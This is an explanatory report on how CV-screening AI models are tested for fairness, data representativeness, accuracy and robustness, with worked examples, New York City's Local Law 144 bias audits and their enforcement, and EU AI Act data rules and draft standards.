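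The choice depends partly on who is harmed by each mistake. If the model rejects a qualified woman, she loses a chance of a job, which is a reason to compare true positive rates. The employer pays for interviews with unsuitable people, so it will care about precision. False positive rates matter most where selection harms the person selected, for example when a court's risk score keeps a defendant in jail. In hiring, an unqualified applicant who gets an interview loses very little, although he may take a place that someone else should have had.

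It also depends on how far people trust the label "qualified". Suppose the recruiters underrated women, and 50 of the women they marked as unqualified, all rejected by the model, could do the job well. Half the women would then be qualified, the same share as among the men, and the model would have found only 105 of those 200 women. Its true positive rate for women would be 52.5 per cent, not the 70 per cent measured in the test. The impact ratio would still be 0.75, because calculating it doesn't require knowing who is qualified. This is the best argument for the impact ratio. Its main drawback is that it can't distinguish a biased model from an accurate one when the groups of applicants really differ in the share who are qualified.

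The law also limits the choice. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for men and women in employment tests, so the company can't lower the pass mark for women to reach 0.8. But an employer whose practice selects groups at unequal rates can defend it by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business, and figures on precision could support that defence.

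If the company can choose its measure after seeing the results, it can truthfully advertise that the model finds 70 per cent of qualified applicants of either sex and leave out the impact ratio. Gerchick and colleagues describe the related risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks whichever data or model gives the most favourable figures. A minimum ratio in the employer's contract guards against this only if both sides agree on it before the test.

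### The evidence a fairness test needs

The laboratory must know which group each applicant belongs to. Many CVs do not state a person's sex, and very few state race, so employers usually rely on a voluntary form that some applicants leave blank. An assessor can also estimate the missing labels. Autischer and colleagues did this for their emotion-recognition model with an adapted version of FairFace, a project for classifying faces by characteristics such as race and age. The nearest equivalent for CVs is guessing an applicant's sex from a first name. This introduces mistakes, which are likely to be more common for names that are rare in the software's data.

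True positive rates, false positive rates and precision also require outcome labels, which record who was actually qualified. The employer's files may show how well the people it hired performed, but not how well the rejected applicants would have done. Nobody can calculate a true positive rate without that information, so someone has to assess a sample of rejected applicants by other means, as the recruiters did in the example.

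An assessor should look at combinations of groups as well as single ones. Suppose 60 of the 400 women are Black, and the model selects nine of them, or 15 per cent. If it also selects 111 of the other 340 women, or 33 per cent, the overall rate for women is still 30 per cent. A report on sex alone would miss the worst result in the data. But nine selections are very few to base a conclusion on, and small subgroups often need a sample of their own.

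The threshold matters too, because the CV-screening model produces scores and each employer decides how many high scorers to invite. The laboratory's figures apply to a threshold that lets through 360 of 1,000 applicants. If an employer invites only the top 50, the ratio of women to men could be very different. An employer should ask for results at its own threshold, or at several thresholds on either side of it.

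The report must also identify the exact model version, and even that version can give different results when the applicants change.

### What the standards on bias ask for

Three documents deal directly with bias in AI systems, and they have different official standing.

ISO/IEC TR 24027, published in 2021, explains how to measure bias. The catalogue entry for the European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), lists measurement techniques and methods for assessing bias in every phase from data collection to use. The laboratory could take its measures from this document, but no model can pass or fail it, because a technical report (TR) contains information rather than requirements.

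ISO/IEC TS 12791, published in 2024, covers how to treat unwanted bias in models that sort cases into classes or predict a number. A developer might use it after a bad test result, for example to decide whether to rebalance the training data or adjust the model. It is a technical specification, which ISO and IEC publish when a subject is not yet ready for a full international standard. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the European standards bodies and the AI Act, stresses that the existing documents are technical recommendations and specifications, not standards.

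The draft European standard prEN 18283 would go further, because it is meant to contain requirements. The European Commission requested it to support the AI Act's rules on data. It matters particularly to the CV-screening company because *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places CV-screening software in the Act's high-risk category and calls bias management critical there. According to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the draft covers how to assess and treat bias both in datasets and in the model itself, such as bias that results from a design choice.

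ETUC reports that the draft's scope covers bias that the provider or deployer does not intend, "in line with their specifications" for the system. This could mean that a company still has considerable influence over what counts as bias, because it writes the specification. The scope also places this within the framework of the AI Act, which should restrict what a company may specify. People who want criteria set outside the company will need to check how the final text handles a specification that tolerates a large gap between groups.

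The draft has moved slowly. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* says a working draft circulated in March 2026 for five weeks of comment. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, still listed the standard as under development. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards institute's project page, now lists a draft dated November 2026 that anyone can order.

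The remaining steps to publication could be quick. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets an AI standard skip the formal vote if it gets enough support in the public enquiry. The committee then deals with comments in the next edition. Enough support is not guaranteed, and the AI Act's quality management standard did not get it in its own enquiry in January 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission would still have to review the bias standard after publication and cite it in the Official Journal before the standard could give a presumption of conformity.

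### New York City's compulsory bias audit

New York City already requires a test of this kind. Local Law 144 forbids employers and employment agencies to use an automated employment decision tool in the city without a bias audit and certain notices. According to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, the city enacted it in 2021 and began enforcement on 5 July 2023. The audit must be less than a year old when the employer uses the tool.

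The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer that gives the CV score the same weight as a recruiter's opinion could therefore conclude that it needs no audit.

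The law prescribes the calculation. If the tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For the model in the example, the summary would show selection rates of 40 and 30 per cent and an impact ratio of 0.75, along with the figures by race. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

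A ratio calculated at the median score can miss a gap that appears at the employer's real threshold. Suppose the 500 highest scorers of the 1,000 applicants include 300 of the 600 men and 200 of the 400 women. Half of each group is above the median, so the published ratio would be 1. But the employer invites only the top 360, the same 240 men and 120 women as before, so the ratio at its threshold is 0.75.

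The auditor must be independent. The city's rules exclude anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or who has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The employer or vendor may still choose and pay the auditor.

The auditor can use records of the tool's real use, including records pooled from several employers. If these are too few for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use other test data. The employer must then post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website, giving the rates, the ratios and the number of applicants left out because their sex or race was unknown. It must also tell candidates that it uses the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

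The law sets no minimum for the impact ratio. It lets an employer publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help an applicant sue under another law. Supporters of testing want both a specified measure and a pass mark, and the city set only the measure.

The audit is also narrow and doesn't cover age, disability or pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that attributes this gap, and the law's narrow definition of a tool, to industry lobbying while the city was writing its rules. The audit may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Because it doesn't account for who was qualified, it can't show whether qualified women and qualified men had the same chance.

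### What employers have published

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not conclude that the other employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether its own software falls under the law's definition, and one that decides it doesn't does not have to publish anything. "Null compliance" is their term for this absence of documents, which an outsider can't identify as lawful or unlawful.

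Gerchick and colleagues, whose team includes staff of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, searched for audits for much longer, from July 2023 until early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, from 31 organisations and at least 11 auditors. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit. According to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap between the two figures is not a rate of evasion.

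The two studies' findings seem to conflict on how evenly the tools select people, partly because one counted ratios and the other counted audits. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 per cent of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 per cent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. A single audit can contain a dozen or more ratios, so a small share of low ratios can affect a large share of audits.

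All of the low ratios in the later study appeared when auditors broke the results down by race, or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. An employer that, like the one in the example, asks only whether a model treats women fairly might miss the groups most affected.

Missing information makes even the better figures uncertain. Race or sex was unknown for some applicants in 83 per cent of the audits, and for most applicants in a few. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assuming that all these applicants belonged to one group and that the tool had selected either all or none of them.

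Suppose that another 100 people had applied in the example without stating their sex. If all of them were women, the model selected between 120 and 220 of 500 women, and the impact ratio is between 0.6 and 1.1. By this method, 70 per cent of the ratios in the published audits could actually be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this extreme assumption is unlikely to be true. When they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28 per cent.

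Three-quarters of the reports used records of real use, 16 per cent used test data, and the source of the rest was unclear. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores at random, so the test provided no information about the tool. Pooling records across employers causes a less obvious problem, because an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

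Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports for 2023 and could match only 13 of them with a report for 2024. Even for these 13, they had trouble interpreting a change in the ratios, because the reports lacked version numbers and nothing else in them showed whether the tool had changed between the two reports.

Some auditors and vendors nevertheless drew broad conclusions. One vendor wrote in a report that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the report omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it did not know the race or sex of most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

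### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and judged the enforcement system "ineffective".

The city relies mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's auditors tested the complaint process by phoning 311, the city's information line, with questions about automated hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75 per cent of the test calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, from DCI Consulting, which carries out bias audits under the law. The city had received very few complaints, but because most test calls never reached DCWP, that is poor evidence that applicants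 had no grounds to complain.

DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. DCWP had made little use of its formal procedure for such reviews or of the city's technology office, which could have helped with the statistics.

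Nobody has yet proved these 17 potential violations. The count probably understates the problem, because the 32 companies came from Cornell University and ACLU lists of employers that had published an audit. The comparison excludes companies that published nothing, so it shows only how well DCWP checked those that had made some effort to comply.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to send complaints to the right place, train its staff, consult the technology office and check whether employers renew their audits each year. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, so firmer enforcement could be expensive for employers.

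However, DCWP declined to set up a process for finding unreported violations, and it did not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. An employer that publishes no audit and sends no notices will therefore usually be caught only if an applicant complains, and an applicant who received no notice may not know that a model scored her CV.

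## How a dataset is tested for representativeness

An assessor can judge whether a dataset is representative only after someone has specified whom it should represent. A fairness test measures outcomes only for the people whose records are in the test data. In New York's pooled audits, that data may include few or no records from the employer's own applicants.

The CV-screening company could build its dataset to represent everyone of working age in a country, everyone who applies to any of its clients, or everyone who applies to the employer now considering a licence. A hospital and a warehouse chain attract different applicants, so a dataset that suits one may not suit the other. The employer has most reason to care about its own applicants. The company can't build a dataset for every client, so it will probably describe the typical mix of applicants and leave each buyer to check how far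 its own differ.

### Three meanings of "representative"

Even when people agree on the population, they can mean three different things by a representative dataset. Some mean that it matches the population's proportions. If 12 per cent of applicants are 55 or over, so are 12 per cent of the people in the data. Others mean coverage, which requires the data to include every group and condition that will occur when the model is used, such as applicants with foreign qualifications, long career breaks or scanned CVs. A third meaning is that the data include enough cases from each group for an assessor to get a usable measure of the model's performance for that group.

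A dataset can meet one of these standards and fail another. A random sample of 300 applicants would match the proportions fairly well but contain only about 36 people aged 55 or over. A dataset with equal numbers from every age group might be large enough to measure performance for each group but match the proportions badly. If the company collected all its data through its own online form, the dataset could have the right share of every age group, in large numbers, and still contain no scanned CVs.

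### Comparing the proportions

Suppose the company compares its training data with the people who apply to its clients.

| Age | Share of applicants | Share of training data | Training share ÷ applicant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 50% | 70% | 1.4 |
| 35 to 54 | 38% | 28% | 0.74 |
| 55 or over | 12% | 2% | 0.17 |

The total variation distance summarizes the mismatch in one number. The assessor adds the differences between the shares, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halves the total: (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.20. A distance of 0 means the two mixes are identical, and 1 means they have no group in common. The result of 0.20 means the company would have to replace one in five of its training CVs with CVs from other age groups to match the applicants.

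The distance doesn't show which groups are underrepresented. Training data with 70 per cent under 35, 18 per cent aged 35 to 54 and 12 per cent aged 55 or over would also have a distance of 0.20, even though the oldest group would have its full share. The ratios in the last column of the table do show this. In the table, the oldest group has only a sixth of the share it should have.

The result also depends on the boundaries between age groups. Merging the two younger groups would reduce the distance to 0.10 without any change in the data, so the company should choose the groups before it does the calculation. Chance also affects the result, but it can't explain this gap, because in a random sample of 1,000 applicants the share aged 55 or over would usually be between 10 and 14 per cent.

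### How many cases each group needs

Suppose the company tests the model on 2,000 CVs from the same archive, with the same age mix as the training data. Only 40 belong to people aged 55 or over, and recruiters judge 20 of them to be qualified. The model selects 14 of those 20, so its true positive rate for older applicants is 70 per cent.

The 95 per cent margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

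where p is the measured rate and n is the number of qualified applicants in the group. With p = 0.7 and n = 20, the margin is about 20 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent. The formula is rough for such small samples. The Wilson interval, which works better for them, runs from 48 to 85 per cent. On either calculation, the employer can't tell whether the model finds most qualified older applicants or misses half of them.

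For a margin of 5 points, the company would need 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.05², or about 323 qualified older applicants. If half of older applicants are qualified, it would need 646 CVs from people aged 55 or over. To find that many, it would need nearly 5,400 CVs if it drew applicants at random, or about 32,300 if it drew them from its own archive, where older people are scarcer.

Selecting 646 CVs from each age group, or 1,938 in total, would take less work. The sample would deliberately not match each group's share of applicants, so the assessor would weight the results by those shares when calculating an overall figure. Suppose half of each group is qualified and the true positive rates, from youngest to oldest, are 76, 74 and 52 per cent. The simple average is 67 per cent, but the weighted average is 72 per cent.

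Comparing groups takes more cases than measuring one. With 323 qualified applicants in each of two groups and rates near 70 per cent, the margin of error on the difference between the rates is about 7 points. Combinations of groups are even harder to measure because they contain fewer cases. If ten of the original 20 qualified older applicants are women, the margin of error for older women is about 28 points.

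### What proportions and counts miss

Even if the company added older people's CVs until they made up 12 per cent of its training data, the model could still treat older applicants badly. If recruiters used to reject older people without good reason, the labels on the added CVs would record those unfair rejections, and the model would have more examples of the pattern to learn from.

An assessor can have two recruiters mark the same CVs separately and measure how often they agree. If they agree on 160 of 200 CVs and each marks half as qualified, they would have agreed on about half by chance. The assessor might therefore report Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A much lower figure for older applicants' CVs would be a warning sign. A high figure doesn't rule out bias, because the two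 recruiters can share a prejudice.

The label may also record something other than ability. A company with no direct measure of ability may use a proxy, such as whether the person was still employed there after two years. An employee who did excellent work but retired after 18 months would then count as a failure.

Cleaning a dataset can change the proportions of the groups in it. For example, some older applicants leave their graduation year off their CVs. Suppose the company discards CVs without one, and this removes 40 per cent of those from people aged 55 or over but only 5 per cent of the rest. The older group's share would then fall from 12 per cent to about 8 per cent.

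Duplicates make a group look larger than it is, so assessors should count people rather than files. If the 20 qualified older applicants in the test data were really eight people who had each applied for several jobs, the assessor would have closer to eight cases, and the margin of error would be about 32 points.

People who never applied are missing from the data, and their absence is the hardest problem to see. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness into who saw job advertisements on Facebook. In France, women made up 93 per cent of the audience for preschool teacher advertisements and 6 per cent for mechanic advertisements, although the advertisements did not target either sex. In October 2025, the French equalities regulator found the delivery system discriminatory. Meta, which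 owns Facebook, rejected the ruling and argued that its algorithms are designed to reach the people most interested.

The investigation measured audiences rather than applications, but an employer that recruits mechanics this way will probably receive few CVs from women. A training dataset could then match the employer's applicants exactly and still leave out most of the women who would have wanted the job. Comparing the applicants with people who hold the relevant qualification could reveal the gap, which is a reason to use more than one benchmark.

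### Training data and test data

The proportion of older people in the training data isn't enough to tell whether a shortage of them will harm the model. Two per cent of 500,000 CVs is 10,000, which could be plenty if older people's CVs resemble everyone else's. If they differ, for example because they describe longer careers in fewer firms, the model may score them badly even with 10,000 examples.

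A company with only 20 qualified older applicants in its test set has too few to tell whether its skewed training data have made the model perform worse for them. It therefore makes sense to repair the test data first. If the model then performs as well for 323 qualified older applicants as for younger ones, the skew in the training data matters much less.

Test data must also be separate from training data, and removing identical files is not enough. If the training data contain a person's CV from March and the test data contain the version she updated in June, the test score will partly reflect what the model learned from her earlier CV. The company should put all of a person's data in either the training set or the test set.

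### The ISO/IEC 5259 series

ISO/IEC 5259 is a series of standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning. Part 1 provides the overview, terminology and examples, according to the catalogue entry for its European edition, CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-1* (2024). Part 2 provides quality measures for characteristics that include representativeness, balance, diversity and completeness. A company can use such measures to quantify a gap, but it still has to decide how large a gap to accept.

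CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024) sets requirements for the process of managing data quality, but doesn't define detailed methods or metrics. Conformity with part 3 therefore wouldn't show how many older applicants the data contain. The data controls of ISO/IEC 42001 have the same limitation.

CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024) covers common approaches to labelling training data, which is relevant to the recruiters' judgements in the example. Part 5, published in Britain as BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 5259-5:2025* (2025), provides a governance framework. ETUC reported that a sixth part, on visualising the results of data quality measures, was out for ballot in February 2026.

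### Article 10 and the draft European standard

EU law will require providers of high-risk AI systems, including CV-screening software, to ensure data quality. This duty will apply to the CV-screening company from 2 December 2027 under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the AI Act and postponed several of its deadlines.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The data must have appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. They must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), a set of slides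 by the convenor of the group that drafts the European data and bias standards, reproduces most of this requirement.

Article 10 therefore partly specifies whom the dataset must represent. The company must consider the people its clients will screen and where they will screen them. If it sells the model in Spain, it can't rely on a dataset that closely matches British applicants.

The article doesn't define how representative a dataset must be. Its reference to statistical properties could include both proportions and numbers of cases, and its reference to the setting is close to coverage, but it doesn't distinguish between the three. A provider can combine several datasets to meet the requirement, so the company could keep its archive and add a separate collection of older people's CVs.

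The provider must also examine its data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. It must identify any data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to deal with them. A 2 per cent share of older people doesn't automatically breach Article 10, but a provider that never counted them, or counted them and did nothing, would have difficulty showing that it had complied.

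The draft standard prEN 18284 is meant to make these duties more specific. According to DIN, it contains requirements and guidance for creating and managing datasets, with metrics and a methodology for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. It covers training, validation and test data for any AI technology. If the final version keeps this scope, assessors will have a common way to measure a gap that Article 10 describes without giving a metric.

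Davenport's outline of the June 2025 draft had separate chapters on raw data and on annotations, the labels that people add to data. It also covered the release, maintenance and retirement of datasets, and the "semantic independence" of test data. That term presumably means that test cases should not repeat the content of training cases in another form. The drafters left methods for removing bias to the companion standard, prEN 18283.

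Outsiders can't yet check how demanding the metrics will be. Nannini and colleagues used the working documents of January 2026 but could describe only the draft's public scope because its contents were confidential. ETUC reported that its drafters had reviewed the draft at a workshop in January and aimed to send it to the Commission by 15 June, before the public enquiry. In July, Portail Qualité still listed it as under development.

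The companion bias standard is further along. Napolitano reports that its draft opened for public comment in October 2026 and that it makes data testing compulsory. Providers must identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes age. They must also set their error tolerances before testing. Under the draft, the CV-screening company would find it hard to leave age out of its counts, or to merge the age groups after seeing an unfavourable result. But the company would still choose its own tolerances and would not have to publish them.

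### The evidence an assessor needs

An assessor can't tell from the data alone whether a dataset is representative, because the data contain no record of whom the company meant to include or whom it left out.

| Evidence | What the CV-screening company would supply | What the assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the target population | The countries, types of job and period, with the source of the applicants' age shares | Whether the comparison uses a suitable benchmark |
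| Provenance records | The source and date of each batch of CVs, and the number of records removed in cleaning | Whether some applicants had no chance of entering the data |
| Group counts | The number of people in each group and combination of groups, separately for training and test data, with the number unknown | The distances, ratios and margins of error |
| Labelling protocol | The instructions to recruiters, the information they could see, and their rates of agreement | Whether "qualified" meant the same for every group |
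| Gap analysis | The shortfalls found, their likely effect on applicants, and the company's response | Whether the company acted on the 2 per cent |

Buscemi and colleagues divide similar checks into controls and tests. They class tracking data sources, changes and versions as controls, as well as checking that a sampling strategy aims for balance. They class the search for representation gaps as a test, but their instruction is to evaluate "whether datasets are examined for representation gaps". An assessor could follow it by confirming that the company had looked for gaps, whatever it found. Technical assurance requires the assessor to repeat the search and report the result.

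### Using sensitive data to test for bias

Counting groups requires data about applicants that a careful company might prefer not to hold. Age and sex are ordinary personal data under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation belong to its special categories, which organisations may process only in limited circumstances. The company can't count the Black applicants in its test data unless it records ethnicity, which creates sensitive records that someone could steal or misuse.

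The AI Act originally dealt with this in Article 10(5). The Digital Omnibus deleted that paragraph and put a broader rule in a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may exceptionally process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must still comply with the GDPR and must meet six further conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
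- The provider limits re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- The provider controls and documents access, so that only authorised people can see the data.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
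- The provider's processing records explain why it needed the data and why other data were not enough.

The condition on other data is difficult to apply, as synthetic CVs illustrate. The company could write pairs of CVs that are identical except for names associated with different ethnic groups, and compare the scores. This would show whether the model's scores change with the name, without using anyone's sensitive data. It would not show how many Black applicants are in the real data or how well the model works for them. The company would have a reasonable case for needing real data for those purposes, though a regulator might ask whether anonymised records could provide the counts.

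Davenport gave two reasons for not standardising the original rule: it was a conditional permission rather than a requirement, and the committee had little earlier work or expertise to draw on. He asked how anyone could standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary". That phrase and the condition about other data remain in Article 4a, so companies still have to interpret them.

The ban on access by other parties could also make independent testing harder. The company might argue that a laboratory working on its instructions is not another party, but Article 4a doesn't say so. A more cautious option is for the laboratory to supply its test software, have the company's authorised staff run it on the data, and receive only the totals. The laboratory would then depend on the company to run the test honestly. Deleting the data also makes it harder to repeat the count later, so the company should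 keep the group totals and methods.

The new article also allows, but does not require, employers that deploy a high-risk system to process special categories of data under the same conditions, to look for biases likely to cause discrimination or other serious harm.

### When the company can't see the training data

The CV-screening company might buy access to a general-purpose language model instead of training one from scratch, and give it instructions for scoring CVs, perhaps after further training on the company's own set of CVs. The company then can't count the older people in the original training data. The supplier might not be able to either, because much of the text that language models learn from isn't made up of records about identifiable people.

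Nannini and colleagues explain that the law treats the general-purpose model and the system built on it as separate, and gives their providers separate duties. The CV-screening company remains responsible for its system, and it can assess any CVs it used for further training, the examples in its instructions and all its test data.

The system provider can also ask its supplier for help. The amended Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act, and breaches can lead to fines. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. The supplier might describe its data sources, known weaknesses and tests for different groups, but the article doesn't expressly entitle the provider to inspect the training data.

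For systems developed without training a model, Article 10's data requirements cover only the test data. A company that only writes instructions for someone else's model could argue that this rule applies to it, but a regulator could reply that the system still depends on a trained model, whoever trained it. Either way, the company needs a sound test dataset, and it has little evidence about the original training data beyond the system's results for each group.

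The company can't check whether the supplier's training data already included the test CVs, so CVs copied from public websites are a poor choice. Recent CVs that applicants sent directly to an employer are safer, as long as the company has a lawful basis for using them and has not already sent them to the supplier under terms that allow training.

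## How accuracy and robustness are tested

An assessor can measure a model's accuracy by counting how often it is right on a sound set of test CVs. Suppose the laboratory reuses the 1,000 past applicants from its fairness test. The model selected 315 of the 450 qualified applicants and rejected 505 of the 550 unqualified ones. It was right about 820 of the 1,000 CVs, so its accuracy is 82 per cent.

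That figure applies to ordinary inputs, meaning honestly written CVs in good condition, like those the company expects. Robustness to changed inputs or conditions needs a separate test. A program that rejected everybody would be perfectly stable, because it would give the same decision however an applicant arranged her CV, but it would be right about only 55 per cent of these applicants.

### What 82 per cent accuracy means

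An accuracy figure needs a baseline for comparison. If only 50 of the 1,000 applicants had been qualified, the program that rejects everybody would have been 95 per cent accurate. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8 per cent accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that never detected it could score about as well.

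Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. The model missed 135 qualified applicants and selected 45 unqualified ones, and an employer that is short of staff may care much more about the first number. Some companies report an F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate (also called recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A system with precision of 87.5 per cent and recall of 70 per cent has an F1 score of 0.78. Swapping the two rates gives the same score, so a buyer who sees only the F1 score can't tell whether false positives or false negatives are more common.

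Accuracy by group can be misleading too. The model is right about 340 of the 400 women, or 85 per cent, and 480 of the 600 men, or 80 per cent. The company could truthfully advertise that its model is more accurate for women, even though the same results gave an impact ratio of 0.75.

If the model's scores are meant to be probabilities, the laboratory can also check their calibration. For example, of 100 applicants with a score of 0.8, about 80 should turn out to be qualified. Buscemi and colleagues include calibration among their tests for accuracy.

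### The same CVs with a new layout and wording

The laboratory now makes a second version of each CV, moving the text from two columns to one and rewording some sentences without changing any facts. Sixty decisions differ between the two versions.

| | Right on the altered CV | Wrong on the altered CV | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the original CV | 775 | 45 | 820 |
| Wrong on the original CV | 15 | 165 | 180 |
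| Total | 790 | 210 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls only from 82 to 79 per cent, because the 15 corrected mistakes partly offset the 45 new ones. But 6 per cent of applicants get a different decision for reasons that have nothing to do with their qualifications. If 30 decisions had changed from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, accuracy would have stayed at 82 per cent.

The choice of metric affects how serious the result looks. Suppose 36 of the 45 new mistakes are qualified applicants who lose an interview, and nine of the 15 corrections are qualified applicants who gain one. The model now selects 288 of the 450 qualified applicants, so its true positive rate has fallen from 70 to 64 per cent. This six-point drop is twice the fall in accuracy.

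Testing an original and an altered CV from each person makes the result more precise. The 95 per cent margin of error on the three-point fall is about 1.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. With 1,000 original CVs and 1,000 altered CVs from different people, the margin would have been about 3.5 points, and the laboratory could not have ruled out chance.

ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft standard on testing neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2025), calls such matched cases minimal pairs. The two versions should differ only in the feature under test, so people need to check the rewording. If "led a team" became "worked in a team", the model may have been right to change its decision.

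Counting changed decisions has the practical advantage of not requiring the employer to know who is qualified. It could alter last year's CVs and count how many decisions change without asking recruiters to judge the candidates. It would need their judgements only to divide the 60 changed decisions into 45 new mistakes and 15 corrections.

The laboratory should also report how much the scores changed. If the cut-off is 60 and an applicant's score falls from 61 to 59, the decision changes even though the score has barely changed. A fall from 85 to 40 suggests a more serious fault. ISO/IEC's draft uses "stability" for whether outputs stay exactly the same and "sensitivity" for whether they stay within a set range.

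### The perturbation, the metric and the threshold

A company that describes its model only as "robust" gives the employer nothing to check. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) divides a robustness claim into what must stay stable and which changes, or perturbations, it must withstand. The first requires a metric, and the second requires a description of the perturbations. The assessor then needs a threshold to decide whether the result is good enough.

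| Subject of the claim | Perturbation or test condition | Metric | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | None | Accuracy | At least 80% |
| Noise | The same CVs, printed and badly scanned | Share of decisions that change | At most 2% |
| Unusual inputs | CVs with a career break of over five years | True positive rate | At most 5 points below the rate for other CVs |
| Deliberate manipulation | Added text meant to raise the score without adding a qualification | Share of unqualified applicants selected | At most 1 point above the rate without the text |
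| A changed population | CVs from a country where the company has no clients yet | Accuracy | At most 4 points below the usual figure |

Passing one test doesn't imply passing another. For example, a model that handles bad scans well may still give low scores to people with long career breaks.

The company also has to say which inputs the model is meant for. ISO/IEC's draft calls these inputs the domain and gives the example of a speech recognition system for German as spoken in Germany. Background noise and words borrowed from English are difficult conditions within the domain. Austrian German is outside it, but a test on Austrian speakers would still help a buyer who expects Austrian users.

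A change in the mix of people can alter a test result even when the model treats each person as before. If 80 per cent of applicants were women instead of 40 per cent, the CV-screening model's accuracy would rise from 82 to 84 per cent, because it is more accurate for women. ISO/IEC's draft treats such a shift as a robustness concern, whether accuracy rises or falls.

Whether a system passes a test can depend on the metric and threshold. With the reformatted CVs, the system passes if the company allows accuracy to fall by up to five points, but fails if the company allows no more than 4 per cent of decisions to change. ISO/IEC's draft therefore requires the organisation to set its threshold before the assessment, taking account of the task, the context and good practice, and to document its reasons.

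Sometimes the robust response is to make no decision. The company could set its software to detect badly scanned CVs and pass them to a recruiter. The laboratory would then test how reliably the software detects them. If it flagged 90 of 100 unreadable scans, it would have scored the other ten as if they were readable.

### Statistical and adversarial tests

The test on reformatted CVs is statistical. The laboratory took a sample of CVs, altered them in a specified way and estimated how often the model would fail. The estimate applies to applicants and alterations like those in the sample, and it has a margin of error.

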